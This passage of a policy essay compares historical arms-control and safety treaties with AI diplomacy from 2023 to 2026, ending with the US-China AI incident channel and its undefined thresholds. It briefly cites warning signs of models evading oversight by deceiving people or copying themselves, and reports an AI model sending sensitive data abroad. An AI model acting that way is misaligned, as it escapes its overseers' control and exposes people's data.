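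Adler's account therefore explains where the idea of limiting defences came from better than it explains why the leaders signed. We may never learn from Soviet sources how many officials were convinced by the idea. In August 1967 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, mentioned a long debate inside his government, according to an American record from the National Security Archive, so some officials probably were convinced. Years of unofficial talks can be useful even if governments don't act on them at once, because negotiators will have a detailed proposal ready when their governments' interests change.

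The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years even though its supporters wanted it for different reasons. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and admitted this in 1989. The United States used the withdrawal clause to leave in 2002 so it could build new missile defences, which was what the Americans who saw the treaty as temporary had wanted.

### Five months after Chernobyl

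On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the radiation and Swedish officials began asking questions. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states accepted it.

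The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines on what to report and how, which IAEA experts had written after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The experts published the guidelines in 1985, but few people paid attention to them until Chernobyl.

The 1986 convention lists where an accident has to happen to be covered: reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, shipments, radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and power sources on spacecraft. It is much vaguer about how serious the accident has to be. A government must notify other countries if radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention does not define that phrase or set a threshold radiation dose, so the government dealing with the accident has to decide whether its neighbours need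 to know.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, Mayak, but Russia denied having had an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone's health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report a release even if the material was its own. A numerical reporting threshold would have ruled out that argument, but it would not have made Russia admit to a release.

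In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a seven-level scale for describing nuclear events to the public, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Mengesha gives the IAEA's standard categories as an example of how officials can avoid arguing over definitions during a crisis. The categories help, but a rating depends on information that may arrive slowly. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7, the highest level, a month after it began, which would have been far too late for a government waiting for a level 7 before acting.

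Chernobyl is a weak reason to wait for a disaster before negotiating, even though it led in five months to a treaty that years of expert work had not produced. Governments could move that quickly partly because they already had a draft to work from. Chernobyl was also unusually hard to hide, because the radiation crossed borders and other countries could measure it. When a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak in 1957 and contaminated a large area, the Soviet government kept it secret for about three decades, and no treaty followed. An AI accident inside a data centre could be just as easy to hide.

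### The biological weapons ban and the secret programme

Governments banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925 but could still make and store them. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought disease was an unreliable weapon and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The United States therefore gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, alongside Britain and the Soviet Union.

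The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or possessing germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it gives nobody the job of inspecting laboratories. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

At about the time the convention was signed, the Soviet leadership began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

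In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the site. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

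Agreement on a treaty's wording is a poor substitute for a way to check compliance. The Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on the wording of the biological weapons ban and on what such weapons could do. The ban failed to restrain the Soviet Union because cheating was easy to hide and each side could imagine that the other was doing it. The two countries agreed much less about the danger behind the ABM Treaty, but satellites could detect a radar under construction.

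Inspections might not have solved the problem either, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought the system would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. An agreement on what AI developers may do inside their data centres could face both objections.

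The convention did some good. Britain and the United States gave up their weapons, and no government now openly defends having them. That stigma may discourage some countries from acquiring them. But for fourteen years the convention also let the Soviet Union appear to comply while violating it on an enormous scale.

### What the precedents have in common

The table lists the international safety agreements discussed so far and some failed attempts. The dates in the third column are judgements, because governments rarely all accept a danger at the same time.

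| Subject | Talks began | Danger broadly agreed | Binding duties took effect | Did they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera | 1851 | 1874 for human transmission, 1890s for the germ | Early 1890s | Mostly; a broader convention replaced them |
| Atomic weapons (Baruch Plan) | 1946 | 1945 | Never | No agreement |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1955 | Late 1950s, though not how much harm they did | 1963 | Mostly; some underground tests leaked |
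| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Late 1950s | 1963 | 1967 | Apparently |
| US-Soviet hotline | 1962 | 1962 | 1963 | Yes |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1925 | 1975 | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons | 1968 | 1925 | 1997 | Mostly, but Syria used them as a member |
| Aircraft hijacking | Late 1960s | About 1970 | 1971 | Mostly |
| Missile defence | 1969 | Never fully | 1972 | Mostly, until the US left in 2002 |
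| Acid rain | Late 1970s | Mid-1980s, later in Britain | 1987, with cuts due by 1993 | Yes, though the treaty may not have caused the cuts |
| Ozone | 1982 | 1988 | 1989 | Mostly |
| Nuclear accidents | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | Unclear |
| Climate | 1991 | 1992 | Limits from 2008 | Mostly among members, while world emissions rose |
| Disease outbreaks (revised health regulations) | 1995 | 2003 | 2007 | Unevenly |
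| Terrorism in general | 1996 | No agreed definition | No general convention | No agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | Not yet | None | No agreement |

Governments often started talking before they agreed on the danger, as they did over cholera, acid rain, ozone and missile defence. Binding limits usually came after they agreed, with missile defence the clearest exception. But agreement on the danger was not enough to produce a limit. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but a ban on making them did not take effect until 72 years later.

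The list is probably too encouraging, because people remember successful agreements and forget the rest. Suppose governments try 40 times to coordinate before agreeing on a risk, and ten attempts succeed. If historians write about all ten successes but only three of the failures, a reader will see ten successes in 13 attempts, or 77%, when the true rate is 25%. Some real failures are little known. In November 1958, soon after the scientists had met in Geneva, Eastern and Western experts met there again to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The talks ended in December without an agreement. American and Soviet negotiators also discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement.

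The bias can also work in the other direction. If a quiet exchange between two governments prevents an accident, there may be nothing to write about. Members' compliance also doesn't prove that an agreement worked, as the acid rain cuts show. A fairer test would list every proposal in one field over a fixed period and count how many led to anything. The cases in the table can show that an early start is possible, but not how often one succeeds.

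The article published by GCSP makes the stronger claim that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical steps. But governments tried to reach broad agreements early in all three fields. In nuclear affairs, they first considered the Baruch Plan, a very comprehensive proposal. The first sanitary conference was also ambitious, and the narrow cholera rules came four decades later. In aviation, a 1910 conference in Paris tried to write a general code for international flight but ended without one. The 1919 convention was also broad, covering airspace, aircraft registration, safety certificates and pilots' licences.

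Governments often try something ambitious, fail, and then find a smaller measure they can accept. This supports starting with modest steps on AI, which could save the years that earlier negotiators lost. Those steps may or may not lead to larger ones. The cholera rules became part of a general health convention within eleven years. But the 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not finish a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

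## What AI diplomacy has achieved without agreement, 2023 to 2026

Governments have been negotiating about advanced AI for only three years, but their record is the most direct evidence available because they disagreed about the danger throughout. At each step, one can compare what they agreed about the risk with what they promised and what they then did.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

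The declaration gave the governments shared names for the dangers and a rough idea of their causes, but it did not estimate how likely each danger was. The governments promised only to identify common risks, study them and meet again, and they kept those promises. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test frontier models, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began leading an international review of the evidence, and South Korea co-hosted another summit six months later.

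In Seoul, in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU made the harder promise to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. China attended but did not sign. The signatories hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The possible warning signs included the ability to help a terrorist group make biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

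To keep this promise, the governments would have had to agree on definitions and on what was unacceptable. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Several governments have since written their own thresholds into national law, and the figures differ widely.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a parallel promise in Seoul. Each said it would publish its own risk thresholds before the Paris summit and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. About a dozen companies had published such policies by spring 2025. The companies did better than the governments partly because each could choose its own definitions, but each can also change the thresholds it sets.

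### Paris, New Delhi and the Manchester Compact

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The organisers had moved the summit's focus away from extreme risks, but this did not make the statement easier for either government to sign.

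Fifteen months earlier, the United States had endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm, but it then elected a president who took a different view. If states wait to coordinate until they agree on the risks, their agreement may last only until the next election.

The new institutes were more durable. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, but both continued to test models.

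At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China all joined. The text was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary. It committed the United States to so little that the country could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

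On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its underlying principle that humans must always keep control of AI is close to what Xi has been saying. Disclosure and independent checks would go well beyond anything in the New Delhi text, and governments would have to define what developers must disclose. American support is doubtful. Eleven days earlier, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

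### Joint tests among friends

The most practical multilateral work has come from a network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. In their first exercise, on a model from Meta, they found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

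The members did not need a common estimate of the danger to do any of this. The United States stayed in the network while rejecting global governance, presumably because better measurement is useful to a government however likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The network is good evidence that states can run common tests without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, but much weaker evidence that rivals can, because the founding members were mostly allies and did not include China.

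### The bodies meant to build agreement

Governments have also asked scientists to narrow the disagreement. Bengio's review became the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of loss of control, and it made no policy recommendations. China was among the backers of the second edition in February 2026, but the United States declined to support it.

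The General Assembly also confined the UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against, to non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore can't assess some of the dangers that matter most between Washington and Beijing, such as the use of AI in nuclear command.

The Singapore Consensus had the narrower aim of finding safety research that even competitors would want to share. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 between researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They could agree on what to study without agreeing on what the studies would show. The researchers' agreement does not oblige any government to fund the work.

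These bodies have given officials a common vocabulary and set of findings, but not a common estimate of the risk. The American government has turned away from two of the three, and its cooperation with China began through other channels.

### Washington and Beijing, 2023 to September 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. American technical experts met Chinese political officials in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

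In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, so they had publicly agreed that one outcome was unacceptable. But the agreement required little of them. The United States had already adopted the policy, neither side offered a way to check the other's command systems, and neither announced any change to its forces.

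Trump and Xi agreed to hold new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. But in June Bessent said that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

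Less than two weeks later, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). American agencies had just accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that Beijing responded to the accusation but still went to the talks.

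This is the clearest case in the record of states starting to coordinate before they agreed on the risks. The official who proposed the channel considered the other country the main danger.

The delegations were at least better matched than in Geneva. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Economic officials therefore led both sides, which makes conversation easier but doesn't bring in people who understand model testing.

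Bessent later told Axios that the talks covered AI agents that nobody controls and cyber or biological attacks by non-state groups (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He thought the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" until a series of events changed their minds, including one in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and it is flattering to Washington. Brown adds that China's spy chief had recently warned of hostile forces using AI to wage "cognitive" warfare against the government, a danger Bessent did not list among the topics.

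### One channel with two names

The two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. Their passages on AI, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are each only three sentences long and almost identical.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
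| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Trump had proposed the new name in a speech at the UN General Assembly days earlier, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026). Berkowitz reports that the White House presented the name as agreed by both sides. But the Chinese-language list of results, in China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout.

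The difference between "SI incident" and "AI incident" probably matters little in practice, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI of every kind. But if the two texts are read literally, with "superintelligence" used as researchers use it, a power cut caused by an ordinary AI agent would not be an "SI incident", while a chatbot's bad medical advice could be an "AI incident". A later American government that wanted to avoid making a call could use the literal reading as an excuse.

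The governments also differ on what the channel is for. At a press conference in Beijing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that China, which had long favoured broad rules made by many countries, had accepted the narrower American approach of safety warnings between a few parties. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Beijing could join the bilateral channel without giving up its position on the UN's role.

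### What counts as an incident

American officials have described the trigger for an alert in at least two ways. In September, they described it as an incident that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). By November, Bessent was referring to serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has published a definition. Huxiu reports that they had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China did not want one side to set the threshold alone.

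A case that CNN reported and Huxiu retold shows how much this leaves unresolved. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

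Washington could say that nothing happened because a human caught the error in time, while Beijing could say that an AI system had almost caused an armed raid on a Chinese ship. It is also unclear which channel the Americans would have used. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication soon, and a near miss at sea might fall under that memorandum rather than the Treasury channel.

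Bessent's phrase about a country's own models creates another gap. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank. A duty to report incidents "involving its models" would fall on Beijing, which may have no idea that anyone is running the model, even though the bank will know about the attack first.

The channel may not have been operational when the governments announced it. A week later, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has publicly reported using it.

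### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If they do, the talks will have moved beyond contact to sharing practices.

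Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a specific definition. His position had moved since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails, but it is hard to tell how far because nobody has said what the guardrails are.

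The Chinese account is more reserved. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but mentions neither an agreement on AI nor a session of the new dialogue.

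The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his full wording, which contains two different rules. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

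Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule would forbid this, while the second would allow it, since shooting down a missile is hardly a major military action. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

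### A start that can grow, or an empty form

| Step | Shared view of the risk | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm | Study the risks and meet again | New institutes, a scientific report, more summits |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None published | Exchange views | No second round under Biden |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Some risks are severe without safeguards | Identify thresholds | No joint thresholds in Paris |
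| Lima, November 2024 | AI should not decide to use nuclear weapons | Keep humans in control | No announced change on either side |
| Paris, February 2025 | Little on extreme risks | Broad principles | The US and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Little on extreme risks | Voluntary cooperation | No binding rules |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Misuse by terrorists and criminals, in the American account | Hold talks | Talks in September |
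| Washington, September 2026 | Unspecified "risks and benefits" | A dialogue and an incident channel | No public definition, staff or use |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control, in Xi's words | "Minimum guardrails", in the American account | No published details |

Governments mostly kept their promises to meet and to study. They broke the one promise that required them to define what was unacceptable, and they never promised to limit frontier models. This fits the view that contact can start early but stricter measures need more agreement. One broken promise is weak evidence, though, and the change of government in Washington might have ended the work on thresholds even if everyone had agreed about the risks in 2024.

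People who see the channel as a start can point to how much it has survived. The two governments announced it within weeks of their quarrel over Amodei's essay. They kept talking through the distillation accusations and new American chip restrictions just before Shenzhen, and the agenda grew from misuse by terrorists to include model testing and military decisions. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes the case for the channel in its title, while acknowledging that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Experts cited in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) also see room for cooperation on weaknesses that both countries share, such as cybersecurity.

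Trump and Xi may have wanted mainly to have something to announce. One news report described Xi's visit as "marked more by pomp than substance" (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Leaving out every definition made the text easy to accept, but it may also have made the channel useless, because officials will have to argue about what counts as an incident while the first one is happening.

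The Cold War hotline is a rough comparison. It opened 71 days after American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement, which specified the equipment and the cable route. By 5 December 2026, 70 days had passed since the Chinese text on the AI channel appeared, and the public still did not know who would answer a call. The AI channel needs no new cable, so it should have been quicker to set up. But the hotline's negotiators did not have to define an emergency, because either leader could send a message about anything.

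Washington and Beijing could fall back on the same rule if they can't agree on which incidents require a warning. Neither would have a duty to report incidents, but they would at least have a working communication line.

### What would tell the two readings apart

The lack of reported calls on the channel so far reveals very little. If incidents serious enough for a call happen at random, twice a year on average, there is a 68% chance of seeing none in 70 days. At an average of one a month, the chance is still 10%. The public also might not hear about a call, since a government that has just admitted a dangerous accident to a rival will rarely want to publicize it.

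Steps that governments take before an emergency would provide better evidence. Some of these steps require no agreement about the risks, so they can distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of shared understanding.

| What happens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nobody names the officials or holds a test call | The governments are not interested; disagreement about risk is no obstacle to either step |
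| Officials are in place, but they argue over whether an event counts | Skipping the definition had a real cost |
| A warning arrives before the news does, and the other side acts on it | The channel works without a shared threat model |
| The two sides exchange test methods, and one changes its own tests as a result | The dialogue has grown into coordination |
| A government stops answering during a dispute over Taiwan or chips | Political trust matters more than definitions |

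Suppose an observer thinks the channel is equally likely to be a real start or an empty form. The observer puts the chance of a test call by March 2027 at 60% if it is a real start and 10% if it is an empty form. A test call by then would raise the observer's estimate that the channel is a real start from 50% to 86%, and the absence of one would lower it to 31%. If the governments announce only half of their test calls, hearing of none would lower the estimate only to 42%. The governments could make the evidence clearer, with almost no downside, by publishing the number of test calls each year without revealing what officials discussed in real calls.

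Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in the United States in December. They could name, in one sentence, who will answer calls on the line. Agreeing on a list of incidents that require a call would take longer, and the negotiation would show how much their disagreement about the risks hinders cooperation.
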